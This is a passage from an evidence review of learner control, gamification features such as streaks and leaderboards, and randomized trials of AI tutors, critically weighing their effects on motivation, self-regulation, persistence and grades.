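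The experiment also added video game features, including stars for good solutions and the option to redo a problem for more stars. Aleven and colleagues (2025), in *An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, report that combining these features with shared control harmed learning. A likely reason is that students used their freedom to collect stars on problems they could already solve. Shared control may therefore work badly when the tutor also rewards students for choosing easy problems.

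A later classroom experiment with 200 pupils in sixth to eighth grade had better results. It also used an equation tutor with shared control, but added features that encouraged pupils to take on new material. Pupils who used this tutor learned more than pupils whose tutor made all the decisions, and they knew more about how to select problems well. This is some of the best evidence for shared control, although the design can't separate the effects of choice and encouragement.

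In the same experiment, pupils who had practised choosing problems with guidance did no better than the others when they later had to select problems, even though they could describe a good strategy. A short period of guided choice may not be enough to teach pupils to use a strategy without support, which is a different skill from knowing one.

### Mastery displays and fear of loss

Learners' choices also depend on what the tutor shows them. Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2025), in *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery*, interviewed six American middle-school pupils as they tried mock-ups of an equation app. In some versions the app made every decision, in others the pupil chose a skill and the app chose the problem, and in others the pupil chose the problem. Bars showed how close the pupil was to mastering each skill.

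The pupils strongly preferred having control, and one described the alternative as "kind of being forced". They wanted to match the work to their mood or to an upcoming test. But they didn't want control all the time. One would let the app choose on good maths days and would personally pick something easier on bad ones. Another thought the tutor should step in if a pupil kept choosing sums like 1 + 1.

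When the pupils saw only their current skill estimates, they tended to pick their weakest skills. When the app also forecast how the bars would change after a good, typical or poor performance, pupils leaned towards skills they had nearly mastered. Four of the six often tried to avoid a drop in a bar, and one expected never again to select a skill with a predicted drop. Six pupils' comments on mock-ups can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a falling progress ring could make a student avoid the problems she needs.

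The simulation by Noh and colleagues gives an idea of how much overpractice that could cause. The table shows the average for their cautious learner, who practices only skills whose estimates can't fall far, with and without limits on which skills she may choose.

| Skills the cautious learner may choose | Overpractice, equations | Overpractice, graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Any skill | 30.3 | 28.9 |
| Only skills further from mastery | 12.9 | 14.5 |
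| Only skills close to mastery | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Without limits, the other seven strategies averaged 1.7 for equations and 3.2 for graphs, and the results for most of them changed little when Noh and colleagues added limits. A tutor could therefore restrict the few learners who keep repeating mastered skills and let everyone else choose freely. The improvement in the bottom row comes partly from the menu's design, which leaves out skills the learner has mastered. The simulated learners also never change strategy, get bored or get discouraged.

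Noh and colleagues warn that limits that are too obvious could reduce students' sense of autonomy. A hidden limit might avoid this, but the student would then feel freer than she is. A designer could also hide any fall in the student's estimate, so that she has no visible loss to avoid. The tutor could still use the estimate to decide when she is ready to move on.

### Weighing tutor control against learner control

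The case for tutor control is strongest for beginners. They gained most from adaptive sequencing in the Python trial, and the older reviews suggest that less able students benefit least from choosing for themselves. If learners who choose their own tasks do about as well as learners on a fixed sequence, and adaptive sequences beat fixed ones by 0.15 to 0.25 SD, a good adaptive tutor probably also beats free choice by a modest amount. But this comparison is indirect and draws on studies from different decades with very different learners and software.

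Enjoyment alone is a weak reason to let learners choose their tasks, since the KidLearn children felt better just from choosing objects. Practice in directing one's own study is a stronger reason, but so far the support for it is mainly theoretical. The equation experiment didn't find that the skill carried over, though a pupil who chooses tasks for a whole year might develop it.

The best evidence for shared control comes from middle-school algebra, where pupils learned more when the tutor offered suitable options and encouraged them to choose well. More experienced students may have less need for the tutor to choose. Those who already knew some Python did as well with a fixed list of problems as with problems chosen by the algorithm, so they might have lost little by choosing their own. None of these experiments gave learners more control as their skills grew, or tested months later how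 well they chose on their own.

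## Tests of points, streaks and reminders in learning apps

A tutor can let the learner choose every task and still push her to keep using it. Tutors usually do this with points, badges, leaderboards, streaks and reminders. Researchers use the term "gamification" for adding game elements to something that isn't a game.

A learner gets points as soon as she does something, so she can see her effort add up. A badge marks a threshold, which gives her something to aim for and perhaps to show her friends. Her position on a leaderboard also depends on other people, so she can improve and still drop in rank. A reminder draws her attention back to the app when she is thinking of something else, usually without giving her any information about her skill.

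Unlike points and reminders, a streak gives a learner something to lose. Suppose she has practised fractions for 40 days in a row. Practising tonight would add one day to the streak, but skipping tonight would erase all 40, even though she would still know as much about fractions as before. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. Since the possible loss gets larger with each day she practises, the pressure to continue should grow too.

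### A semester with badges and a leaderboard

Hanus and Fox (2015), in *Assessing the effects of gamification in the classroom*, followed 71 students in two courses through a 16-week semester. The courses had the same curriculum, but one had badges and a leaderboard.

Intrinsic motivation was similar in both courses at first. By the second survey it had fallen in the gamified course and risen in the other, and the gap remained at the third. Students in the gamified course also became less satisfied with the class. Reported effort rose by about the same amount in both courses over the semester, so a teacher watching how hard students worked might not have noticed a problem.

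Hanus and Fox also conclude that gamification lowered final exam scores by lowering motivation. According to passages from the paper on Hypothes.is, a site where readers annotate texts, motivation was 0.30 points lower in the gamified course, and each extra point of motivation was associated with 4.59 more points on the exam. Together, these estimates imply a loss of about 1.4 exam points. But the link between motivation and exam scores is a correlation, and students who enjoy a course may do well in it for other reasons. Gamification had no significant effect on exam scores once motivation was held constant.

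The study compared only one course of each kind, so any other difference between the two classes could explain the results. The questionnaire also included statements such as "I felt that it was my choice to do the task". A lower score could therefore mean that students felt less free, found the work less interesting, or both.

### Twenty-two minutes with points

Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017), in *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, separated the features that Hanus and Fox had combined. They asked 273 people, whose average age was 33, to write tags describing the mood of 15 abstract paintings. They randomly assigned each person to see no game elements, a score of 100 points per tag, that score with a leaderboard, or that score with levels to reach. The leaderboard showed four fictitious rivals, and passing them required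 the same scores as reaching the levels.

The table combines two personality groups that Mekler and colleagues report separately. Motivation and autonomy are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Tags written | Intrinsic motivation | Felt autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No game elements | 54.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Points | 64.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Points and leaderboard | 75.6 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Points and levels | 73.1 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

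People with the leaderboard wrote 39% more tags than people with no game elements, and the tags were about as good. The differences in motivation and autonomy were not statistically significant. The features changed what people did, but there was no sign that people felt controlled or lost interest.

The features didn't make people feel more competent either. Mekler and colleagues suggest this was because nobody told them how many tags would be a good result. Someone who doesn't know whether 6,000 points is a lot learns little from that score.

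The experimenters had also removed most sources of pressure. The participants were volunteers, the instructions avoided words such as "must" and "should", and the study took about 22 minutes. The experiment therefore shows that points do not have to feel controlling, but pupils whose teacher checks their points could react differently. *Gamification Absolved?* (2014), a commentary on an earlier experiment by the same group, likewise argues that the findings correct simplified versions of the undermining effect but do not disprove it.

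### Pooled results for interest and felt autonomy

Meta-analyses of gamification mostly find that it increases motivation, but they often mix intrinsic motivation with other outcomes. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* covers 31 school studies. *Gamification on Mathematics Engagement and Motivation in Secondary School and Higher Education* (Ratinho, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) pools 11 studies whose measures range from interest to confidence in maths. A third meta-analysis looks specifically at intrinsic motivation and psychological needs in 35 classroom interventions. *Effects of reward strategies in gamified learning on academic performance* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites that meta-analysis for its findings on rewards.

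| Studies | Outcome | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | Motivation of all kinds | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
| Maths, all 11 studies | Motivation of all kinds | 0.38 | 0.11 to 0.66 |
| Maths, without the weaker studies | Motivation of all kinds | 0.11 | −0.37 to 0.58 |
| 35 classroom interventions | Intrinsic motivation | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| 11 of the 35 | Felt autonomy | 0.64 | 0.14 to 1.14 |
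| 12 of the 35 | Felt competence | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.55 |

The large effect in schools overstates the gain in interest, because extrinsic motivation rose more than intrinsic motivation in the same meta-analysis. The effect was also much smaller among primary pupils (0.31) than among secondary pupils at the next level up (1.02).

The rise in felt autonomy is the most surprising result, since the worry is that it would fall. One possible reason is that gamified courses often change more than the scoring. Some also let students choose among assignments or choose their own route through the material, which could make them feel more autonomous even if the badges had no effect. The estimate is also imprecise, with an interval that runs from a very small effect to a very large one.

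None of those 35 interventions used a free-choice measure. In the laboratory reward experiments that Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled in 1999, questionnaires missed much of the harm that appeared in behaviour, and they could miss it here too.

Students can also react in opposite ways that an average doesn't show. Ratinho and colleagues found practically no difference between competitive and non-competitive designs overall. But they describe one study in which competition left already motivated students with less reason to take part, and another in which leaderboards motivated some students and made others feel less autonomous. In a third study, students lost interest when they stayed near the bottom of a leaderboard or couldn't earn difficult badges, and these may be the students a school most wants its software to help.

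### What app companies test

Companies can run much larger experiments than universities, but they usually measure how much people use the app. When Duolingo's engineers tested their reminder algorithm, it raised the number of daily active users by 0.5% and the share of new users who came back by 2%. Duolingo had 64.9 million daily users in late 2026, so a 0.5% rise would be about 325,000 more people a day.

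The test compared one way of choosing reminders with another, so it can't show what would happen if Duolingo sent none. Those results also don't show whether the extra users found the language more interesting, learned more of it, or kept studying after they left the app.

Duolingo has also tested less strict streaks. It reported that learners who could take the weekend off without losing their streak were slightly more likely to be back a week later. This suggests that the strictest streak isn't necessarily the best even for engagement, perhaps because learners who lose a long streak are at risk of quitting.

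Figures such as Khan Academy's half a million streaks in a week are weaker evidence than these tests. Committed learners are more likely to keep long streaks, so comparing people with and without streaks would make the feature look effective even if it did nothing. To isolate the effect, a company would have to hide the streak from a random group of users.

### After a streak breaks

*On or Off Track* (2023), by Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch, reports seven studies of people who could see a log of their own behaviour. People were more likely to continue an activity when the log showed an intact streak than when it showed a broken one. This was true even when they had done the same amount, so the difference came from how the log presented their record.

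Silverman and Barasch conclude that people treat keeping a streak as a goal in itself. This resembles Nguyen's value capture, in which a number replaces the purpose it was supposed to serve. If a student practised only to learn Spanish, missing practice on Tuesday would give her no reason to skip it on Wednesday.

A broken streak did more damage when people blamed themselves for the break, and less when they could repair it. Repairs therefore help learners, but they also help the company by restoring what learners are afraid to lose. Duolingo's "Streak Revival" campaign could have helped both learners and the company.

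Comparing intact and broken streaks can't show whether streaks do harm overall. A learner who practises for 60 days because of a streak and then quits may still know more than one who never had a streak and quit after ten days. The harm would be clearer if the streak left the first learner less willing to practise than she would have been without it.

### Whether most educational AI relies on these features

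Sepinoud Azimi claims in *Who Designs the Designer?* that most educational AI relies on streaks, points, badges and notifications, but gives no source or count of products. Azimi also cites a review of 118 papers that found 53 uses of language models in education, all of which involved processing content and none motivation. If the developers of those systems ignored motivation, they probably didn't build them around streaks. However, the review covers research, and commercial apps may differ.

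Duolingo best fits the claim that tutors optimizing learning metrics undermine learners' autonomy. It has streaks and guilt-inducing reminders, and its staff receive a bonus that depends on daily use. Khan Academy fits partly. It has streaks and gems, but learners switch on the streak reminders themselves, and its mastery levels measure skill. MATHia's rings also track skill, and they show a student when she can stop. KidLearn's algorithm needs only a record of right and wrong answers to choose exercises. The main danger with the general models behind most chatbot tutors is that they give away answers.

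The claim is therefore reasonable for some popular consumer apps but unsupported for educational AI as a whole. Azimi notes that 95% of students already use AI for academic work. Much of that use probably involves general chatbots, which typically have no badges or leaderboards. Mekler and colleagues also found that participants felt about as autonomous with points as without them, which counts against treating every such feature as controlling.

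### Novelty and short trials

A new game can be exciting simply because it is new. In the meta-analysis of 35 interventions, those lasting one to three months had the largest effect on intrinsic motivation (0.61), while those lasting more than a semester had a slightly negative effect, close to zero. *Demographic Trends in Digital Lifelong Learning in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a review that also found short-term benefits for engagement but warned that motivation may decline with longer exposure.

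The longer studies may have differed in other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that the benefit wears off. But it is reason not to assume that a six-week result applies to someone with a two-year streak. Novelty could also hide harm, because excitement about the game might raise a learner's questionnaire scores while she loses interest in the subject.

Studies that combine gamification with newer AI do little to fill this gap. *The Brand War* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a writing game with AI feedback on 29 students in Taiwan, in a single session of about 80 minutes. Students could use their feedback passes to attack rivals, but only five did, which suggests that learners may ignore a competitive feature. *The human touch in AI* (Ma and Chen, 2025) followed 150 learners of English in China for 16 weeks. The group with AI games and a teacher's support improved most, but all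 three groups used gamified tools, so the study can't isolate the effect of the game elements.

### When a feature informs and when it presses

Learners seem to prefer informative features. *Gamification with Purpose* (2025) reports a survey in which respondents found progress bars the most motivating of ten game elements, followed by achievements and feedback. Virtual currency and avatars were less popular. *Does Gamification Improve Student Learning Outcome?* (Bai, Hew and Huang, 2020) reviewed 32 qualitative studies and found that learners liked getting feedback, recognition and goals. Those who disliked gamification said it added nothing useful or made them anxious or jealous.

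These are stated preferences, but they match what cognitive evaluation theory predicts. A count gives a learner useful information if it tracks her skill and she knows what a good result would be. It puts pressure on her if someone else can hold it against her, or if she loses it by taking a break. By this standard, a private progress bar mostly provides information, while a public leaderboard provides information but also creates pressure, especially for learners near the bottom.

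Streaks are the least informative of these features because they only record attendance. They may still suit an adult who has decided to practise daily and wants help keeping to it. But for a child whose teacher requires the app, the risk of losing a streak adds a penalty to work she already has to do. A developer could keep the record and reduce the pressure, for example by showing a monthly total, such as "22 days this month", that a missed day doesn't erase.

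## Trials of generative AI tutors that measured motivation and self-regulation

In several randomized trials of generative AI, students reported how they managed their learning, how interested they were, or how much control they felt they had.

### Assigned help and help on request

Dai and colleagues ran two five-week trials with 387 physics students at a high school in southwest China. The school doesn't allow smart devices in classrooms, so the students used paper instead of typing to a chatbot. They marked the homework problems they had got wrong, a system scanned the sheets, and the school printed the feedback.

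The first trial, with 121 students, tested assigned help. Two groups got their wrong problems back two days and seven days after submitting them. One of these groups also received AI-written hints that encouraged the student and pointed to the relevant ideas without giving the solution. Students in this group could check the workbook's answers afterwards. The other group had only the workbook's answers. A control group reported errors but got nothing back.

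In the second trial, with 266 students, help came only on request. One group chose both the problem and the kind of help: a hint, an explanation of a concept or more practice. In a shared-control group, students picked the problem and an algorithm picked the kind of help. A control group got neither.

The table shows effects in standard deviations compared with the control groups, leaving out shared control. A dagger marks statistically significant results.

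| Earlier physics scores | Assigned AI hints: exam | Assigned AI hints: self-regulation | Workbook answers: exam | Workbook answers: self-regulation | AI on request: exam | AI on request: autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 0.107 | −0.477† | −0.043 | −0.973† | 0.378† | −0.117 |
| Middle third | 0.101 | −0.169 | −0.539† | 0.003 | −0.029 | −0.204 |
| Bottom third | 0.673† | −0.312 | 0.743 | −0.193 | −0.196 | −0.383† |
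| All students | 0.212 | −0.279 | 0.051 | −0.379 | 0.032 | −0.274† |

Dai and colleagues found that assigning AI hints raised low achievers' exam scores, while high achievers learned no more and reported less self-regulated learning. Offering help on request raised high achievers' exam scores but reduced low achievers' autonomy. They recommend more compulsory support for low achievers and more freedom for high achievers.

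The interviews suggest why. The researchers asked six middle and low achievers about the help these students had requested, and five said they had only glanced at it or hadn't tried the problems. Some high achievers turned their feedback sheets into personal notebooks.

The high achievers' loss of self-regulation in the first trial may have come from the review system rather than the AI. Their self-regulation fell by 0.973 SD with workbook answers and no AI, nominally twice the fall with AI hints, though the two effects didn't differ significantly. In both groups, the system decided which problems students should review and when. Strong students who already had their own way of reviewing may have dropped it to keep up with the system's.

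### How far the subgroup results can be trusted

The two trials include 36 comparisons within groups formed by dividing the students into thirds, counting each part of the autonomy questionnaire separately. If the help had no effect on anyone, about two of these comparisons would be significant by chance. Seven were significant, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, but it could explain some. The groups were also small. The fall of 0.477 SD comes from comparing 15 high achievers with 14 other high achievers.

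A significant effect in one third of students and not in another doesn't show that the effects differ. With help on request, autonomy fell by 0.27 SD more among low achievers than among high achievers. Based on the published standard errors, that difference has a standard error of about 0.24, so it could easily be chance. The difference in self-regulation in the first trial could also easily be chance. There is stronger evidence for the difference in exam scores with help on request, which is 0.57 SD with a standard error of about 0.22. The case for giving high achievers more freedom therefore depends more on their exam results than on their autonomy.

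The fall in autonomy among all students who could request help is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on subgroups. But only 48% of these students used the help. If using it caused all of the harm, the users' autonomy would have fallen by about 0.57 SD, which is a lot for an average of nine requests answered on paper the next day.

The trials also used different questionnaires, so the sizes of the declines they found are not directly comparable. The first had 15 items on self-regulated learning. The second covered learner autonomy more broadly, including students' beliefs about teachers' authority and their relationships with classmates, and only scores on the part closest to self-regulation fell significantly. Both questionnaires rely on students' own accounts of how they learn, and neither is a standard measure of how autonomous they feel.

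Shared control had no significant effect on exam scores or autonomy. Some students said they didn't know what kind of feedback they would get, so they didn't know how to use it. In the more successful algebra experiment, the tutor offered suitable options and pupils made the final choice, so they knew what to expect.

Achievement may also be the wrong way to group students. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text, with or without an AI tutor. The tutor most helped students who knew less at the start but regulated themselves better, meaning they reported less procrastination and less liking for distractions. Good grades and good study habits often go together, so Dai and colleagues' high achievers may have benefited because of their study habits.

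### Metacognitive laziness

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that a paragraph doesn't answer the question. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) used "metacognitive laziness" to mean a habit of avoiding this thinking when a tool can do it.

A trial in the summer of 2023 had 117 university students spend two hours writing an essay in English, their second language, and another hour revising it. While revising, each student had help from ChatGPT, a human writing expert or automated checklists, or had no help. ChatGPT could give advice but was not supposed to write the essay.

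In the trial by Fan and colleagues, students who used ChatGPT improved their essays by about two points more than each of the other groups, but gained no more knowledge. On a questionnaire afterwards, they rated their interest and enjoyment at 3.51, compared with 3.59 for students helped by a human expert, 3.60 for those given checklists and 3.29 for those without help. The groups did not differ significantly in interest and enjoyment (p = 0.358) or in how much pressure they felt.

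The researchers inferred the laziness from clicks and keystrokes. Students with ChatGPT often moved between the chatbot and their drafts, while students without help more often went from their drafts to the readings. But the ChatGPT group also opened the instructions and marking criteria more often than the unaided group, and planned and monitored their work about as often. Students with a human expert also read less than the unaided group. Asking a chatbot to check a draft could be either lazy or a sensible use of an adviser.

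Later papers have treated metacognitive laziness as better established than this. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes it as a recurring pattern, especially among novices, in which quick, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that would prompt people to check. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) adds that handing such work to AI can "stunt intrinsic motivation". Its source for that claim appears to be Fan and colleagues' trial, which found no difference in intrinsic motivation.

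Other trials don't show a loss of interest either. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students with AI enjoyed learning more and shifted time from writing to reading and searching, whereas Fan and colleagues' ChatGPT users had read less. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports that college students felt more engaged and motivated with a purpose-built AI tutor than in class. In *Interact More, Learn More?*, an AI tutor made no significant difference to students' interest in an introductory marketing course.

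But enjoyment doesn't guarantee lasting learning. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, test score gains faded for students who had the AI write for them.

### Control over an AI lecture

In *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome*, researchers at Tsinghua University asked 125 undergraduates directly about their sense of control over their learning. Some attended a teacher's lecture in person. Others watched recorded lectures and could open a separate chatbot. The rest had an AI instructor that used the same slides and script and spoke in a synthetic copy of the teacher's voice. These students could pause the instructor or interrupt with questions.

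Students with the AI instructor rated their control 0.73 points higher than students in the lecture hall and 0.42 points higher than those with the recordings. But the researchers wrote the four-item scale themselves, and it includes things like setting one's own pace and allocating one's own time. Students can't pause a live lecture, so the gap between the AI instructor and the lecture hall partly reflects the format.

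The comparison with the self-paced recordings is more informative because students using them could also control their time. The AI group asked roughly seven more questions than the recording group, and being able to ask without opening another program may have made them feel more in charge.

Control of this kind also differs from feeling autonomous, because a student can set the pace of a course she resents having to take. Students' reported engagement didn't differ between the three groups.

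The AI group scored about 13 percentage points higher than the lecture group on an immediate test. The paper reports the recording group's results inconsistently. In the text, the AI group scored 11 points higher than the recording group, but in the results table, the recording group scored 11 points higher than the lecture group. If the table is right, students learned almost equally well from the two self-paced formats, and the AI instructor's main advantage was that students felt more in control.

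### Whether the tutor cares

A program can offer choices and useful feedback, but it may be less able to meet learners' need for relatedness. To test this, researchers have kept the help the same and changed only who learners think is giving it.

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, one person secretly played both the human and the AI tutor. The median relatedness score was 19 out of 24 for the supposed human and 16 for the supposed AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.038, against a threshold of 0.0125 corrected for multiple tests). Competence scores were identical. In interviews, 11 of the 27 students questioned whether an AI could offer real care or connection, and one preferred knowing that a person "has got my back".

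Some students worked harder for a human tutor, but others were uncomfortable with one and worried about making mistakes or asking too many questions. A tutor that seems to care less may therefore put less pressure on those students.

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, gave 148 adults an online coding tutorial with feedback from a single language model. They told some participants that the feedback came from a human teaching assistant and others that it came from AI. Participants who believed the feedback came from a human, or weren't sure, worked 28% longer than those who waited just as long for feedback labelled as AI, but this result missed the stricter threshold set in advance.

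Of the 50 people in the human-assistant group, 23 didn't believe what they had been told. They wrote simpler code and were less interested in the task than people who knew they had AI feedback. On a single question about interest, disbelievers averaged 3.83, believers 4.52, and the two AI groups 4.22 and 4.37.

Morris and Maes randomly assigned the labels but couldn't control who believed them, and people who accept what they are told may also be more enthusiastic about tutorials. When believers and disbelievers are combined, average interest is about 4.20, no higher than in either AI group, so the human label showed no overall benefit on interest. Participants also felt about equally judged whichever label they saw.

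### A teacher beside the chatbot

Chiu, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023), in *Teacher Support and Student Motivation to Learn with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether teachers could provide support that a chatbot lacks. In the study, 123 tenth-grade pupils used a Hong Kong railway's customer-service chatbot, which was not generative AI, to write an English conversation for tourists. Half worked alone, and the others had teachers who explained the task, gave feedback on how they used the chatbot and praised their work.

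Pupils with teachers reported more relatedness but less autonomy than pupils who worked alone. Chiu and colleagues suggest that those with teachers felt watched and took care not to misspell words in front of them. The relatedness result is less certain because the follow-up test and the discussion report more relatedness among pupils with teachers, while the regression coefficients, read with the coding the paper describes, indicate more among those who worked alone.

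The effect on intrinsic motivation depended on pupils' self-regulation scores. Pupils with low scores enjoyed the chatbot more with a teacher, while those with high scores enjoyed it more alone. This resembles Dai and colleagues' advice to give stronger students more freedom. But the self-regulation score came from three questions, mostly about why pupils study English and whether they follow their teacher's suggestions, so it is a poor measure of how well they plan their work.

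### What learners can report

Questionnaires can measure things that a tutor's records can't, such as whether a student felt pressured or thought anyone cared. They measure dependence less reliably, because a student who lets a chatbot plan every solution could still truthfully agree with every item on the Tsinghua scale.

Students' confidence can be misleading too. In *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026), generative AI raised computing students' confidence in their learning more than one of the two alternatives did, but it led to the worst quiz results of the three. A lower self-rating can also be ambiguous, because a student who sees how a good hint breaks down a problem may judge his own methods more harshly without having become worse at using them.

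Fan and colleagues, Chiu and colleagues, and Morris and Maes each measured a single session, when a chatbot may still have been a novelty. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which students' interest in language tasks with a chatbot dropped sharply after they first used it. Dai and colleagues' study lasted five weeks, but even that may be too short for students to abandon study habits or build new ones.

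### The untested objective

These trials varied who chose the help, what kind of help students got, or who students thought was providing it. None compared tutors built for different objectives. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues varied the objective, but only with simulated students. A direct test would give real students two versions of the same tutor, one trained to increase immediate success and the other to improve later independent work, and ask both groups the same questions.

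Without such a test, researchers could easily blame a metric for harm that has another cause. In Dai and colleagues' first trial, the system returned wrong problems on a fixed schedule and was not designed to maximize anything, yet high achievers reported less self-regulated learning.

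## Trials that measured persistence, participation and unaided performance

A student who enjoyed working with a chatbot may still give up once it is gone, and a questionnaire can miss this. Several randomized trials instead recorded how many problems people solved alone, how often they skipped one, how much they took part in a course, or whether they finished a lesson.

### Fractions after the chatbot disappears

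*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, some as long as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, while the control group had no AI help. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Both groups saw the correct solution after a mistake, and both could skip any problem by pressing a button.

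On the last three problems, people who had just lost access to the AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Part of that gap probably arose because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who couldn't do fractions failed this check in the control group but could pass it in the AI group by copying answers. The analysis left out 43 of the 163 control participants and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions from the start than the AI group.

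Liu, Christian and colleagues acknowledged the flaw and fixed it in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone began by solving three easy problems alone, and the researchers used only those results and an attention check to decide whom to keep in the analysis. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, 11.7% and 12.9%. This time the control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared when the AI did. A third experiment, with 201 people, used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test.

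| Experiment | Solved alone: after AI | Solved alone: control | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the improved fractions experiment (p = 0.24). That experiment was the largest of the three, and AI reduced problem solving by 0.20 SD in it, less than half the 0.45 SD reduction in the first experiment. The evidence that AI makes people solve fewer problems alone is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that it makes them give up more often comes from the flawed first experiment and the small third one.

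The results also don't show that AI damaged anybody's ability, because the gap could come entirely from missed practice. The control group had practised on every problem before the test, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. Missing that practice would still matter to someone trying to learn fractions.

### Answers, hints and no AI at all

After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers, 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. The table shows how each group did. Its first column is calculated from the changes Liu, Christian and colleagues report.

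| Group | Solved before AI | Solved after AI | Skipped after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took answers | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Ignored the AI | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control | 76% | 77% | 7% |

Only the people who took answers did worse than before. This doesn't show that hints are safe and answers are harmful, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The 37 people who ignored it (third row) worked without help, just as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and the people who took answers may have been less so.

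Results on the three easy problems at the start can't rule this out, because participants in every group left only about 1 or 2% of them unattempted, too few to show who would give up on harder ones.

### Whether skipping measures motivation

Liu, Christian and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low motivation, independent of ability. They had told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, so someone who wanted to do the task could try it without losing anything.

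But a participant had nothing to gain by guessing either, because the pay was the same. Someone who has copied eleven answers may not know how to start the twelfth problem, so if she skips it, the cause could be a lack of skill rather than unwillingness to try.

Skipped problems count as unsolved, but they explain only part of the AI group's lower solve rate. Among the problems people attempted in the improved experiment, the AI group solved about 79% (0.71/0.90) and the control group about 83% (0.77/0.93). In the first experiment, the figures were about 71% and 83%.

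Skipping also isn't a free-choice measure, because these participants were doing a paid job. Skipping a problem suggests they put less effort into that job, but it is weak evidence that they found fractions less interesting. There is no sign that they felt controlled either, since the instructions encouraged them to use the AI however they liked.

Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest a different cause. People who see a chatbot finish problems in seconds may come to expect that speed, which makes ordinary work feel slow. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. The change in expectations could wear off within an hour or build up with daily use, but the experiments can't show which because they lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately.

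### An open chatbot and a guarded one

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025) randomly varied an AI tutor's behaviour to test how giving answers affects pupils. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning: A Simulated Randomized Control Trial*, which reviews their method, describes a sample of nearly 1,000 pupils in 50 classrooms at a large Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher first went over a maths topic. Pupils then practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version with guardrails, or only their textbooks and notes.

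Pupils who had practised with the open chatbot later did worse without it than pupils who had never had it. Both chatbots ran on the same model, but the guarded one had instructions to get pupils working on the problem instead of just giving the answer. Fischer and colleagues write that the guarded version eliminated the harm, while Liu, Christian and colleagues write that it partly reduced the harm.

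This comparison is stronger evidence than the one between people who took answers and people who asked for hints, because pupils didn't choose which version they used. It shows that the harm depended on how the chatbot responded. In both this trial and the fractions experiments, AI improved people's results while they had access to it, so a school that looked only at practice scores would have preferred the open chatbot to the textbook.

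### A course assistant at Maryland

The University of Maryland tested its own chatbot in ordinary courses in the autumn of 2025. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost asked for a trial before the university offered the chatbot to all 40,000 students. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using materials each instructor had selected.

In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add an AI tutoring chatbot to their courses, and followed all 30 instructors' students, 2,379 in total. When they compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the chatbot. If grades follow a bell curve, the average student with access would rank below about 64% of the students without it. Participation on the course website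 was also 0.90 SD lower with the chatbot.

The result for all courses is less certain. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a conference version of the paper, reports a 0.29 SD fall in grades across the full sample, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. Most researchers wouldn't call that significant. The full sample also includes instructors whom the researchers matched because they taught similar courses, and those instructors can still grade differently. Comparing sections of the same course avoids this problem but leaves even fewer instructors.

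The researchers assigned the chatbot to instructors rather than to students, and thirty instructors is a small number for such a trial. One strict grader lowers the marks of a whole class, so if a few more strict graders were assigned to the chatbot group by chance, its grades would be lower even if no student used the chatbot. The large sample of 2,379 students doesn't prevent this, because students of the same instructor share the same grading.

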